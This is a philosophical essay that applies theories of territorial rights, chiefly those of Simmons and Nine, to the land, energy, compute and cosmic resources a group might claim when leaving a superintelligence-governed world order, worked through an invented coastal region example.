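# Territorial and resource claims of groups that leave a superintelligence-governed order

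## What a leaving group would be claiming

Territorial rights are the rights states claim to make law on a part of the Earth's surface, control its resources, and decide who and what crosses its border. Political philosophers neglected them until fairly recently. Margaret Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Territorial Rights and Territorial Justice*, attributes this partly to the influence of John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) assumed a closed political society that people happen to be in and cannot leave. More recent theories deal with states and peoples, and with disputes such as contested borders and secession.

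A superintelligence-governed order is a stranger case for the same theories. It is a worldwide political order in which an AI far more capable than humans makes or enforces the basic decisions. Some of the people under it (the leavers) may want to withdraw from its authority as a group, leaving behind the order and the rest of its population (the remaining order). In every case considered here, the leavers have permission to go, and the dispute is over what they may take with them.

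In an invented example, a coastal region has 5 million of the world's 10 billion people. Before the superintelligence, it produced $100 billion a year, about $20,000 per person. It now produces $30 trillion of the world's $20,000 trillion a year, because it hosts 1% of the world's compute (the chips, data centres and running time on which AI systems depend). The region contains a fishing port, pasture, idle moorland, and a solar field and data centre that the superintelligence built. The example gives the region different shares of the world's people (0.05%), product (0.15%) and compute (1%) because these shares are easy to confuse.

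### Emigration and secession

Allen Buchanan distinguishes secession from emigration in his book *Secession* (1991), which John Tomasi reviews in *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*. Emigrants move out of a state's reach and dispute only its power to stop them from leaving. Secessionists stay where they are and try to escape the state's reach by, in Buchanan's words, "redrawing the boundaries so that one is not included within them". Secession therefore always involves a claim to territory, unlike emigration. The 5 million would be emigrants if they boarded ships and left the port, the pasture and the data centre behind.

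Buchanan was writing about states that border other states. A worldwide order has no outside, at least on Earth, so people emigrating from it need either a place that the order has vacated or a place off the planet. Moving to a vacated place also requires redrawing a boundary, which makes emigrating less distinct from seceding than it is in his account. Buchanan separates "peripheral" secession, the common kind, from "hole-of-the-donut" secession, in which the remainder state completely surrounds the departing territory. If a worldwide order also governs the sea, every secession from it on Earth is the second kind, even when the departing territory has a coast. The leavers' trade, travel and power cables would all run through the remaining order.

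Permission to leave does not settle whether a group has a valid claim to part of the territory. An order could consistently let 5 million people go and keep the solar field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* separates consensual secession, such as Norway's negotiated departure from Sweden in 1905, from unilateral secession. Most of the philosophical argument is about whether unilateral secession requires that the group has suffered injustice or only that a majority votes for it. Assuming permission sets that argument aside, but not the question of territory, on which the major theories of secession are incomplete, according to the same entry.

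Two of Buchanan's cases show where a claim to land might come from. The Baltic republics could say that the Soviet Union had annexed them unjustly and that by seceding they were taking back stolen property. In that case, a prior claim to the territory justifies the secession. In the other case, a group of Polish Jews fought from 1941 to 1945 for a sanctuary state in part of occupied Poland. They were justified by self-defence, which Buchanan thinks could give them a claim to territory that they did not have before. The coastal region, as described, can use neither argument, because nobody stole it and nobody is trying to kill its people. Its claim to the coast has to rest on something else.

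### Territory, property and the bundle of rights

Land is the part of the Earth's surface that water does not cover. Moore uses "territory" to mean the area over which someone has jurisdiction, which is the right to make and enforce law. Territory usually extends out to sea, underground and into the air. Property is a right to use a thing, exclude others from it and transfer it.

These rights can overlap in one place. In Public Ethics Radio's *Anna Stilz on Occupancy Rights* (2013), the political theorist Anna Stilz uses her own house as an example. Her right to rent it out or repaint it is a property right. New Jersey's right to make the laws that regulate what she does with it is jurisdiction. The third right, occupancy, is the right to go on living in a place, and it belongs even to homeless people and children, who own nothing there. A change in one of the three need not change the others.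 A fisherman could keep his boat shed when a new government takes over the port. Likewise, the remaining order could still own a data centre on land where the leaving group makes the law, much as companies own buildings in foreign countries today.

Philosophers disagree about whether property or jurisdiction comes first, and Moore counts this among the fundamental divisions in the field. Followers of John Locke hold that people own things before there is any state and bring their property with them when they consent to form one. Most other theorists think that jurisdiction comes first, because a society's laws determine how anyone acquires or transfers property. If the Lockeans are right, the coastal region can base its territorial claim partly on ownership of the pasture. On the other view, the deeds are products of the legal system that the region is leaving and cannot by themselves show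 who should govern the pasture next.

Territorial rights, like property rights, form a bundle. David Miller (2012) divides them into jurisdiction, control of resources and control of borders, as does Amandine Catala's *Territorial rights* (2017) in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Governments often hold some of these rights without the others. Canadian provinces legislate on education, health and natural resources but have no border controls between them. EU members in the Schengen area make most of their own law but do not check people at their shared borders.

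Since the parts are sometimes held separately in practice, an argument for one does not establish the others. According to the review *Moore's Political Theory of Territory* (2016), Moore's 2015 book has one chapter on whether jurisdiction brings rights over resources and another on borders, where she defends only a qualified right that other values can outweigh. The people of the fishing port should live under laws they accept, and that is a reason to give them jurisdiction. It does not obviously entitle them to bar other fleets from the fishing grounds or to turn away a family from the remaining order that wants to settle there, and it does even less to show that $30 trillion a year is theirs. The leavers would need a further argument to claim the region's income, which is most of what is in dispute.

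*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, points out that a government with jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily control its infrastructure or data. One reason is that states also claim authority over their own nationals, including companies, wherever they operate. After a secession, the remaining order might use this principle to keep directing whoever runs the region's data centre. If the operator is the superintelligence itself, it is unclear what its nationality would mean.

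### What a theory of territory has to answer

Moore sets three questions for any theory of territorial rights: who holds the right (a nation, a people or a state), what value justifies it (such as peace, justice or self-determination), and why it covers this particular place. Lea Ypi, in *Permissive Theory of Territorial Rights* (2010), instead requires a theory to justify a right to settle, a right to exclude, and a right to do both with reference to a particular territory. Both lists require a theory to explain the link to a particular place. Philosophers call this the particularity problem, and it is probably the hardest item on either list.

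Immanuel Kant argued that people who live side by side cannot avoid affecting one another, so justice requires them to submit to a common law. That is a strong argument for having a state, but not for having any particular one. Moore takes an example from Miller in which a group lives midway between neighbours who are founding state A and others who are founding state B, while some of its own members would like a state C. All three might govern justly, and Kant's argument gives no reason to choose one over the others. Stilz, interviewed by Morales-Gálvez (2021) in *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, asks why, if just government were enough for a right to rule, a just state couldn't extend its boundaries simply by extending its rule.

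A superintelligence-governed order claims everywhere, so it never needs to explain why it should govern one place rather than another. Moore remarks that the logic of Kant's account seems universal, although Kant opposed a world state. A group that leaves does have to explain why it has a claim to a particular place, which is the particularity problem. Suppose 5 million leavers claim one coast, and the remaining order offers them an equally good one on another continent, with a port, pasture and as much sunlight. If their theory shows only that they are owed a decent amount of land, it gives them no reason to refuse. They would need a theory that solves the particularity problem to justify insisting on the coast they claimed.

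Attempts to solve this problem often rely on two ideas. The first is the occupancy right, a person's right to keep living in and using the place where their life is established. Stilz defines it as a right to live there permanently and use the area for social, cultural and economic practices. On her account, it also requires others not to remove the person, to let them return, and not to interfere in ways that undermine what they do there. She means it to be weaker than ownership. It does not necessarily include the income from the land or the natural resources in it, and it cannot be bequeathed, though children who build their own lives there acquire their own occupancy right.

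In the coastal region, then, occupancy would protect the port, the homes and the pasture. It would give the group little claim to a moor that nobody uses, and perhaps none to the earnings of the solar field. *Occupancy rights* (2020), a reply to Stilz, objects that this definition of occupancy mainly serves settlers and peoples who move in predictable patterns. Herders who changed their routes every year would find it harder to show where their life is established.

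The other idea is the Lockean proviso. Locke thought that people could come to own unowned land by working it, provided they left enough and as good for others. Under this condition, someone could fence a pasture in an empty country but not the last pasture left. Applying the condition requires a baseline against which to measure others' loss. Locke was thinking of farmers, but the condition is not limited to them. If it binds the leavers when they fence the moor, it seems also to bind a superintelligence that covers the world's sunny plains with solar panels, assuming a superintelligence can acquire property at all.

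### Land, energy, compute and cosmic resources

The leavers might claim land, energy, compute and a share of cosmic resources, meaning matter and energy beyond Earth. Theories of territory were developed for land, and the other three resources differ from it.

A contributor to a symposium on land at Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a political philosophy blog, points out that an occupant who leaves a plot cannot take the labour that went into its buildings and improvements. By contrast, a group that secedes and keeps the land also gains what others invested in it. In the coastal region, this includes the foundations of a data centre.

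The solar field has to stay where it is, but cables can carry its electricity elsewhere, so one side could hold the field while the other receives an agreed share of its output.

Chips can be moved, so the remaining order could remove the processors from a data center and leave the departing group only the building and its cooling system. It could also keep the processors and let the group use them remotely, in which case the group would have compute without possessing any hardware.

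AI models are easier still to divide, since both sides can have a copy. They would more likely dispute who may run the copies, for what purposes and on whose chips. Copying also creates a problem if some digital minds are persons who want to leave. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes how easily someone could "resurrect" a digital person from a saved copy, and suggests a right to exit certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected to it. Without such a ban, a digital person's exit would be incomplete if their backup stayed on the remaining order's servers, because they could be reloaded there.

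Distant stars are different because no one lives there. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion and notes that humanity is the only known claimant. Nobody has worked, made a home or buried their dead there, and a group's connection to a place usually rests on facts like these.

### Existing work on leaving AI rule

Five quick searches of preprints and the web found no publication that applies a theory of territory to a group leaving AI rule, but that is thin evidence and such work may well exist. The searches did find related work. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers AI agents as producers and enforcers of law, and how they would affect legal theory, doctrine and institutions. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) discusses whether the human legal order would remain sovereign beside a superintelligence. *Farewell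 to Westphalia* (2025), on crypto-based governance, denies that physical territory must be under the control of some sovereign nation state, and draws on an argument that sovereignty resides in social relations before it attaches to land. Applying the theories of territory to the coastal region therefore extends them, and the theorists who proposed them might reject some of the steps.

An undated post by a user called kh, *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, comes closest to treating the subject directly. ("Fooming" is slang for an AI's runaway self-improvement; AGI is artificial general intelligence.) kh wants every living person to have the option of moving to a galaxy where AGI is banned forever, except for any AGI needed to enforce the ban. Nothing from the rest of the universe may affect what happens there, even if the inhabitants waste their resources or turn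 fascist.

In the vocabulary of territorial rights, the leavers would be emigrating and gaining nearly the whole bundle of rights: full control of resources, a sealed border, and jurisdiction over everything except the ban. This exception is large. kh concedes in a footnote that the AI enforcing the ban will plausibly have to stay ahead of the humans in that galaxy forever, so the leavers would still live under a superintelligence, though it would enforce only one law.

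kh argues that the request is modest by comparing it with an even division, which would give each person roughly 10 reachable galaxies. The count of 4 billion galaxies implies about half a galaxy for each person now alive, a twentieth of kh's figure. The difference matters for small groups. kh thinks that AI self-improvement will have failed massively unless each person is assigned at least a thousandth of an equal share, and infers that even 100 people should be able to have a galaxy of their own. On the lower count, a group would need about 2,000 people to qualify for a galaxy.

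The post uses no theory of territory and hardly needs one, because any suitable galaxy would do for a leaving group. It therefore avoids the particularity problem, which is how to explain why a group has a claim to one particular place rather than another. The problem does arise for the people of the coastal region, because they want the coast they already live on.

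## Simmons: land that individuals use and bring with them

A. John Simmons, a philosopher at the University of Virginia, derives a state's territory from individual landholdings. He set out this view in *On the Territorial Rights of States* (2001) and developed it in his book *Boundaries of Authority* (2016). In his view, a government has rights over a piece of land because the people who use that land have agreed to live under it. Governing the land well is not enough without their agreement. The review of *Boundaries of Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives his example of the United States moving its border several miles into Mexico, governing the strip fairly and making everyone in it a citizen. The Mexicans living there would still have a complaint. The people of the coastal region would presumably have one too if a superintelligence had extended its rule over them without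 asking.

The 2001 article lists a right to prevent dismemberment among the territorial rights that states claim. An order that lets its people leave might still assert that right over the land.

### From a field to a territory

The argument comes from Locke. In section 27 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, reproduced in Harvard's *Lecture 8*, he starts from the premise that each person owns their body and its labour. Someone who works on an unowned thing mixes something they already own with it, so nobody else may take it, as long as enough and as good is left for others (the Lockean proviso). People acquire land in the same way, and each person owns as much as they till, plant and can use the product of.

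Simmons reads the mixing of labour less literally. He holds that people come to own a thing by making it part of their projects. They have an interest in governing their own lives, and they can carry out few plans without some control over physical objects.

The owners then consent to a government. *Claiming Territory in an Entangled World* (Barbieri 2025) explains that for Simmons this consent can be tacit and extends only to what a just society needs. It includes obeying the law within limits, accepting majority rule and placing one's land under the state's jurisdiction. The last of these comes from Locke, who writes in section 120 (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that when people join a commonwealth, they and their possessions both become "subject to the Government and Dominion of the Commonwealth". The state's territory is then the sum of its members' holdings, plus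 some modest common land for uses such as worship, assembly and recreation. This gives a simple answer to the particularity problem, which is that the leavers can claim this coast because their houses and fields are on it.

Section 120 also creates a difficulty for them, because Locke writes that the land stays subject to the commonwealth "as long as it hath a being". If the region's farmers accepted the superintelligence's rule, even tacitly, their farms came under it too, and the order could let the farmers go while keeping jurisdiction over the farms. If they never consented, the order never had rightful jurisdiction over the farms. Which case applies depends largely on how the order came to power, which the example leaves open. Simmons allows that consent can lapse, which might release the land, but only on a condition that may be hard to meet.

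### What counts as using land

In *The Lockean Theory of Rights* (1992), Simmons says that a person owns only what has become, and remains, part of their purposive activities. Anything "spoiled, wasted, or lying unused" belongs to nobody. Locke similarly says in section 38 that if the grass in an enclosure rots on the ground, the land counts as waste and someone else may take it.

The port and the pasture pass this test, because people moor boats at one and graze animals on the other. The claim to the fishing grounds is weaker, because Locke describes the ocean as a common that still belongs to all mankind and says fishers own only the fish they catch. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Simmons would let a state exclude outsiders from its waters only as far as it must to carry out its morally required functions, such as defence.

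Most of the moorland does not qualify under Simmons's account. He accepts common land but, as Barbieri points out, excludes the vast uninhabited areas that states claim for future expansion or defence. A corner of the moor where villagers hold a fair might qualify.

What happens to the pasture is less clear if nobody in the region works. The region now produces $6 million per person each year, 300 times as much as before, and machines could do all the herding and fishing. If owning land required work, people would lose their land as they automated that work. Simmons's account is broader, because a project does not have to be a job. A man who takes his boat out on Sundays is using the port, and a family that keeps sheep for pleasure is using the pasture.

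An owner who never visits the pasture and only receives a monthly payment from it has a weaker claim. Simmons denies that states can claim resources such as oil if their subjects value those resources only for the wealth they create. Applying this to a private pasture extends his view beyond states. If the extension holds, leavers who use their land for a hobby could keep a claim to it that they would not have if they only drew an income from it.

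This generous idea of use could also justify claims to too much land. Suppose the leavers say their project is to keep the moor wild. Conservationists do pursue such projects. But if leaving land alone counts as using it, a thousand people could claim a continent by intending not to touch it. Simmons emphasizes activities, so it would fit his view better to require that the leavers do something on the moor, such as maintaining paths or counting birds, and that they started before anyone else used the land.

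### The solar field and lasting title

The example leaves out how the superintelligence acquired the site of the solar field. On Simmons's theory, who gets the land depends on that history.

Suppose first that local farmers sold the site freely. Simmons, following Locke, holds that a buyer takes land subject to the government that the seller had joined. If the farmers had consented to the order, the site would stay under it after they left. If they had only leased the site, they would still own it and could bring it with them, subject to the lease.

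If the superintelligence took the site without consent, the farmers have a much stronger claim. Locke says in section 138 that even the supreme power in a state may not take anyone's property without their consent. But he treats the majority's consent to a tax as the taxpayer's own, so a compulsory purchase under laws that the farmers had accepted would be harder to condemn. Without such a law, the farmers keep their title. Simmons thinks an owner's right can survive "any number of unjust transfers of the thing over any period of time" and that it passes to heirs, so the farmers' grandchildren could claim the site fifty years later. Ownership of the panels on the site is a separate question. Locke counts turf cut by his servant as his own, but it is not obvious that anyone owns a superintelligence's work in that way.

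Third, the superintelligence may have built on idle land that nobody owned. It would then own the field as the first user, assuming that it can own things and left enough for others. If it cannot own things, the best claim might belong to the people whose projects use the electricity, many of whom could live on other continents.

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron disputes the idea that title lasts. His Supersession Thesis, as Harrison (2021) describes it in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, holds that circumstances can change so much that present demands of justice override demands arising from a historical wrong. Waldron applies it to land that European settlers wrongfully took from the Maori in New Zealand. Harrison replies that such changes may supersede a claim to get the land back while a claim to reparation survives.

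If the solar field now powered the hospitals of half a continent, Waldron's argument might let the remaining order keep it. Under Harrison's, the order would still owe the farmers something. Simmons would say the farmers still have title, but he accepts that competing considerations can override a right without extinguishing it, so in practice his answer might be close to Harrison's.

The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews tests the idea of lasting title with the example of Mercia, a kingdom that Vikings conquered and settled over a thousand years ago. If an amateur genealogist proved that he was mostly of Mercian descent, Simmons's principles would seem to give him some remaining claim, perhaps to a symbolic share of the land or an apology. The reviewer finds this implausible, since the man's life has nothing to do with Mercia.

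Simmons doubts that anyone could trace the history of land well enough to settle disputes. A superintelligence with access to every archive might trace more of it, which could hurt the leavers as well as help them. The search that led to the solar field's return to one farming family might also find people in the remaining order whose ancestors had lost the pasture to that family.

### Holding idle land against outsiders

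Miller argues in *Lockeans versus Nationalists on Territorial Rights* (2019) that property of this kind is too weak to support a state's territory. If people own only the land they continue to use, newcomers may take over land that its owners neglect, so citizens would have to keep using their land to keep the country's territory intact. The state's laws might give owners stronger rights, but those laws bind only people who consented to them, and the newcomers did not.

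Miller has human newcomers in mind. The remaining order could send machines onto the moor the day after the region left, and cover it with solar panels before the new government had met. Locke supplies a justification in section 37, where he estimates that an acre of enclosed, cultivated land yields ten times as much as an equally rich acre lying in common, so whoever encloses it benefits everyone. But he says in section 34 that nobody should meddle with what another person has already improved when equally good land remains. The order therefore could not take the working pasture merely because it would use the land better.

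In *Boundaries of Authority*, Simmons says that people continue to own what they have acquired, including land they neglect, unless they deliberately abandon it. Miller compares this to a convention that a towel on a sun lounger reserves it for the whole day, and sees no moral reason why ownership that begins with use should continue after the use stops. In *Rights and territories*, Simmons (2019) replies that property rights based on labour are stronger and more enduring than Miller suggests.

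One argument in Simmons's favour is that people's plans can include periods when they don't use their land. A farmer rests a field for a year so that it will yield more later, and someone who spends three years nursing a parent in another town may always have meant to come home. Simmons justifies property by people's need to make and carry out plans, and they could not make long plans if they lost their land at every pause. This reasoning protects a resting pasture and probably an empty house, but not a moor that nobody has ever used, because nobody has acquired it.

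Simmons can therefore answer Miller about land that people have stopped using, but not about land they never used. He might not see this as a defect, because he says that states' claims are weakest over things their subjects neither use nor actively pursue.

The leavers also have a remedy that most states lack, which is to hold the moor by a treaty that covers all outsiders. Miller's outsiders are strangers who have promised nothing, but here all the outsiders live under one order, which could agree in the exit settlement to leave the moor alone. A strict Lockean would still ask whether that treaty bound people in the remaining order who had never consented to its government.

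### A fair share of a growing world

Simmons's other limit is that nobody may take more than a fair share of the Earth. He describes this share as a right of access that becomes ownership only when a person puts the land to use. The size of the share can change with circumstances, and he says little about how to measure it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reads his example of castaways on an island as suggesting that each person is owed access to 1/n of the Earth's surface, where n is the number of people alive.

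If 10 billion people divided the Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land equally, each would get about 1.5 hectares. The 5 million leavers would be entitled to roughly 75,000 square kilometres, about the area of Panama. If their homes, port and pasture cover less than that, they can keep them all. This measure is crude because it counts a hectare of Antarctic ice the same as a hectare of pasture.

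The reviewer doubts that equal areas matter, and compares a Tokyo resident with a member of a nomadic hill tribe in Burma, who needs far more space. Equal shares would seem to require the tribe to give up land or let the Tokyo resident move in, though she probably wouldn't want to move there. Many people in the remaining order might be just as uninterested in the leavers' coast. The superintelligence might care more if it were short of sites for solar panels.

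Miller also considers a less demanding reading, which defines a fair share as enough land and resources for a minimally decent life. The leavers could then keep an area much larger than Panama, as long as everyone else had enough. But he thinks this reading departs from Locke and needs a defence. If two people live on an island and one takes most of the good land, that person needs more justification than the fact that the other can survive.

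On either reading, population growth elsewhere could force a state to shrink. Simmons accepts this and discusses an island whose inhabitants must reduce their holdings when newcomers arrive. Miller objects that governments can influence population growth, for example by funding family planning clinics or paying people to have fewer children. A state that lets its population grow and then demands its neighbours' land makes them bear the consequences of its own choices.

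If the remaining order doubled its population after the exit, the leavers' equal share would fall to about 37,000 square kilometres, although they had done nothing. The superintelligence might have more control over its population size than any government has had. If digital minds counted as people with a claim to land, it could add billions of them by copying. The order could take most of the coast this way without breaking any promise about the border.

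Simmons could reply that the new people did not choose to exist, and that a child born in the remaining order needs land as much as a child born on the coast, whatever the order's population policy. That is true, but it does not show that the leavers should provide the land, because the order chose to grow and has almost the whole planet on which to house the new people.

A Lockean could adopt a rule that a state must meet the needs caused by its own deliberate growth before asking anything of others. Miller allows that states may have to give up territory to people whose land has become uninhabitable through pollution or rising seas they are not responsible for, and the rule could make the same exception. The rule would protect the leavers from most of the danger, but it would also make a newborn's share depend on what her government had decided. That is hard to reconcile with Simmons's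 view that each person has a right to a fair share.

### Dissenters inside the leaving region

Suppose 1% of the region's people, or 50,000, want to stay under the superintelligence, and they own farms, flats and quays throughout the region. On Simmons's theory, the other 4.95 million cannot bring that land with them, so the new territory would be full of holes. Real states look different, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that a government with jurisdiction over scattered plots would struggle to protect people's rights, which is part of the reason for having a government. For instance, a fire that started on a dissenter's farm could spread to land under a different law.

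According to Barbieri, Simmons replies that dissenters whose land is surrounded would eventually consent, or that the two sides would have reasons to exchange land until each had a continuous territory. Barbieri adds that a state made of disconnected pieces would still be a state. Hillel Steiner's *May Lockean Doughnuts Have Holes?* (2008) also defends the individualist theory, against Cara Nine's charge that it is incoherent. The leavers cannot consistently object to holes, since their own region would be a hole in a worldwide order.

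A surrounded farmer would normally consent eventually because he needs his neighbours' roads and markets. But a superintelligence could supply his farm by air indefinitely, so he might never consent. Exchanging land is more promising, because the remaining order could afford generous compensation. Some dissenters would still refuse because they want the farm they already have. The leavers could hardly call this unreasonable if they had refused an equally good coast on another continent.

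Simmons rejects the view that a majority in any region may take the region out of a state. According to Miller, he says little about secession beyond a footnote near the end of *Boundaries of Authority*, where he says that people must periodically reaffirm their consent to a state's authority and that secession may be permissible where consent has lapsed. Miller asks who decides that consent has lapsed, and whether one majority vote for independence would be enough evidence.

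The footnote also requires that a secession create "no newly trapped minorities or individuals". Miller takes this to mean that anyone who will neither consent nor emigrate can block the secession. One such person could then stop the other 4,999,999 from taking the region out of the order, unless they could buy her out.

The leavers may be able to avoid this veto by excluding the holdout's farm from their territory. If being trapped means living under a government without having consented to it, she would be surrounded but not trapped, because her farm would stay under the remaining order. On this reading, leaving such holes in the territory makes the exit permissible.

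Excluding holdouts' land from the new territory does not help a holdout who owns none. A tenant may want to keep her flat and remain under the superintelligence's rule. If her landlord consents to join the new territory, the building becomes part of it, and she must then consent too, move out or stay there against her will. Barbieri objects more generally that Lockean theories will always leave some people without property, and that money cannot fully replace what they lack.

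Miller's veto therefore returns as soon as one tenant refuses to go, even though the superintelligence has permitted the exit. Yet blocking the exit would force the other 4,999,999 either to give up their homes or to stay under a government they no longer accept. Because the footnote forbids only "newly" trapping individuals, it favours whichever government is already there, and it is hard to see why a theory based on consent should do so.

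## Nine: territory earned by establishing justice

If a territory belongs to a group rather than to the individuals in it, the tenant who refuses to leave has no veto. Cara Nine, a philosopher at University College Cork, defends a Lockean theory of group territorial rights. She adapts Locke's idea that people gain rights over land by working on it. In her version, a collective does this work by making and enforcing law, and it gains jurisdiction over the land rather than ownership.

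Nine (2008), in *A Lockean Theory of Territory*, says that the central function of a territorial right is to give its holder the power to establish justice in a region. In *Land and Justice* (2016), she explains that a farmer earns a particular field by making it more valuable, and that a state earns a territory in the same way when it uses the territory's resources to create justice there, which is the value it adds. Her answer to the particularity problem is therefore that a group's claim covers the place where its institutions have established justice.

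### Why the holder is a collective

Nine rejects the individualist version because of a dilemma about secession, which the philosopher Mathias Risse sets out in his review of her book *Global Justice and Territory* (2012). If individuals are allowed to withdraw themselves and their land from a state whenever they like, the state never really had a right to rule them. If they are not allowed to withdraw, they have no alternative to staying, so their membership is hardly a contract.

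Risse thinks Simmons can accept that people may withdraw. Simmons already regards nearly all existing states as largely illegitimate, and his notion of territorial rights is weaker than Nine's. Samantha Fritz's 2026 article *Locke(d) in a Dilemma* raises the problem of piecemeal territory against Locke himself.

On Nine's theory, the new territory would have no gaps. The 50,000 dissenters in the coastal region would keep their farms and quays as property, but the region's law would apply there, as it would in the tenant's flat. This makes the coast much easier to govern. It also means that the leavers could rule their own dissenters without their consent, which the leavers would not want the order to do to them.

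According to Risse, Nine thinks a group can hold territory only if it has shown that it can meet people's needs in a minimally just way and its members share a conception of justice. She starts from needs because individuals can't secure clean water, sewers, schools or public order on their own, so someone has to coordinate them across an area. The group need not be a nation, and it is distinct from its state. Nine thinks people keep their territory if their state collapses, which would be hard to explain if the state had held it.

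A qualifying group gains a claim to a particular place when the value there is "significantly attributable" to its work building a just political system. Risse illustrates this with the Orcs in *The Lord of the Rings*, who dig elaborate mines and dungeons to prepare for future misdeeds. They have worked the land thoroughly but have no claim to it. Even a just group's claim is weak, meaning it may have to be reconciled with other groups' similar claims to the same place.

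Nine's theory gives the region a stronger claim to the unused moor than Simmons's does. If the region's laws protect streams on the moor that supply the port with water, the moor is part of what the region governs. Risse remarks, however, that Nine's reasoning makes claims to deep underground resources or Arctic regions implausible.

### Who made the coast just?

Suppose the superintelligence has governed the coast for thirty years, running its courts, land registry and water system itself. The region has grown far richer, but Nine would care about how much more justly people live. If the courts are honest and everyone has clean water, the superintelligence's administration seems to have done most of what earns territory, so the coast appears to belong to the remaining order.

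Nine never applied her theory to an AI, and a single AI fits it badly because it has no members who could share a conception of justice. A million copies of it would presumably agree with one another, but Nine justifies territorial rights by what individuals need to be free and live well, and it isn't clear that the copies have these needs. If some digital minds did, they might form a collective or belong to one. Otherwise the superintelligence is more like a state, which on her theory governs a territory but isn't the ultimate holder of the rights to it.

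A better argument for the remaining order is that the superintelligence works for humanity as a civil service works for a country. Its courts would then count as humanity's courts, and all 10 billion people would be the collective that had earned the coast. This argument depends on whether people can change the superintelligence's laws or replace it. If they can, they govern themselves through it. Otherwise, they have received justice without showing that they can provide it, and they lack self-determination, which Nine thinks is the purpose of a right to territory.

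Humanity would also need a shared conception of justice. Barbieri, who opposes proposals for a global political community, notes that people might agree on basic rights such as life and education and still disagree about abortion, taxes and criminal penalties. Nine can hardly require agreement on all of these, because few existing countries would meet that standard. If agreement on basic rights is enough, humanity might qualify too. Barbieri also worries that a global polity leaves dissenters with nowhere to go. Allowing exit partly addresses this concern, but less so if the order keeps all the land.

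The leavers have to meet the same conditions. If their region kept its own council, judges and water board under the superintelligence, as a province does in a federation, they can point to working institutions and claim some of the credit for the result. If the superintelligence did all of this work, the region may not have any practising judges. The leavers could point to how they ran the coast before the superintelligence governed it, since Nine allows a people to keep its rights while its state is failing. But after thirty years many of the officials from that time would have died, and it is unclear when an old record stops counting.

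Wanting to leave doesn't give a group a shared conception of justice either. A religious movement that wants stricter laws might vote for exit alongside libertarians who want hardly any, and the two could be unable to agree on a criminal code the following year.

Nine's Lockean principles include efficiency as well as desert. Risse notes that these conflict, since desert concerns past actions and efficiency concerns future results, and that Nine acknowledges the conflict without discussing it much. Efficiency threatens the leavers' claim more than desert does, because a superintelligence could probably always run better courts than they could. If the most efficient governor always had the best claim, nobody could take land out of the order. The leavers' best reply is that Nine also counts autonomy and requires only minimal justice. A group that governs itself tolerably well meets that standard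 even if someone else would govern better.

Even if the region won the territory, it might not own the resources there, because Nine treats jurisdiction over people and resources as essential to territorial rights, but not ownership of the resources. She does accept exclusive claims to resources even when they maintain global inequality, so the region would not have to give up income merely because it produces three times as much per person as the world as a whole. But she bases a group's claim to resources on its use of them to build a just community. If the region built one on its old income, its people would struggle to show that justice now requires 300 times as much.

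### A record that only the incumbent has

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this use of Locke is "purely retrospective". A state that governs an area keeps other groups from governing it, so its record can't show that it has done more than they would have. The theory also offers no way to choose between two groups that each hope to found a state in the same region. This is a serious problem for the leavers, since a worldwide order has a record everywhere and groups under it may have none because the order never let them govern.

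Walmsley and Nine (2014), in *The Emergence of Borders*, answer a similar criticism from Moore. They argue that borders are "weakly emergent", meaning that they result from interactions too complex to predict but can be explained afterwards. Their example is a flock of birds, which forms a V without any bird planning it because each one adjusts to its neighbours. Borders likewise arise from negotiation, law and the balance of power. They argue that people can therefore use a theory of territory to judge an existing border, but should not expect to draw one from it in advance.

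This reply seems to confuse where a border will fall with where it should fall. Nobody can reliably predict a close election, but people can agree beforehand that whoever gets the most votes should take office. The reply may also be weaker when one side is a superintelligence. Weakly emergent features are unpredictable in practice, but Walmsley and Nine accept that someone can derive them by simulating the system. A superintelligence might be able to simulate the coast under either government, though the leavers would have reason to distrust the result, since the order would be judging its own case.

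Nine says that the only way to learn how these factors will produce a border is to "run them and see". As practical advice, this suggests a better reply than the one she and Walmsley give. The order could grant the leavers provisional jurisdiction over the coast for ten years and let them build a record. If their courts and water system met the minimal standard, they would have earned the territory in the way Nine describes. A state fighting a secession would rarely offer such a trial, but this order has already agreed to let the group go. The trial would still depend on the order's generosity, because the theory does not require an incumbent with a good record to offer one.

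Miller (2012) objects to any theory that grounds territory in a state's having raised the land's value. His own account suggests why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miller holds that the people who live on land make it valuable, for instance by irrigating fields and building cities, and that their connection to it comes before any state. Crediting the state would then reward the wrong party. The fishing port might have stood for centuries before the superintelligence arrived and gave it better courts, and it would be strange if providing those courts counted for more than building the port.

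Nine can reply that she credits the collective behind the state, so the people who built the port may be the same people who earned the territory. She can add that building a harbour, unlike running a fair legal system, is not a reason to let someone make law. This is a good reply if the coast was justly governed before the superintelligence came, because the earlier community would then have its own claim. If the earlier government was corrupt, the superintelligence may have been the first to establish justice there.

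Much then depends on how high Nine sets the standard. Risse thinks she sets it too high, because under it even a decent society that fell short of justice would have no right to territory. He suggests she could relax it without giving up much. A lower standard would help the people of the coast, because their old government would be more likely to have met it.

### Peoples who have lost their land

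Rising seas may cover the whole territory of Tuvalu. Nine argues that its people could have a claim to territory elsewhere, based on a version of the Lockean proviso. She extends Locke's limit on what a farmer may fence off to exclusive rights more generally. On her version, an exclusive right has to change when its exercise severely threatens the values that justify it. States hold exclusive territory so that peoples can govern themselves justly, so some border may have to move if the existing ones leave the Tuvaluans nowhere to do this.

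The new land must be suitable as well as available. Risse says that a plot the size of Central Park would be too small for Tuvalu, and that Tuvaluans could not continue their way of life in rural Siberia. Because other states have claims too, Nine proposes "nested self-determination", in which the displaced people govern themselves inside another state's territory, possibly without any land that is entirely theirs. Risse's proposal is similar, but he doesn't insist that everyone be able to move to the same place.

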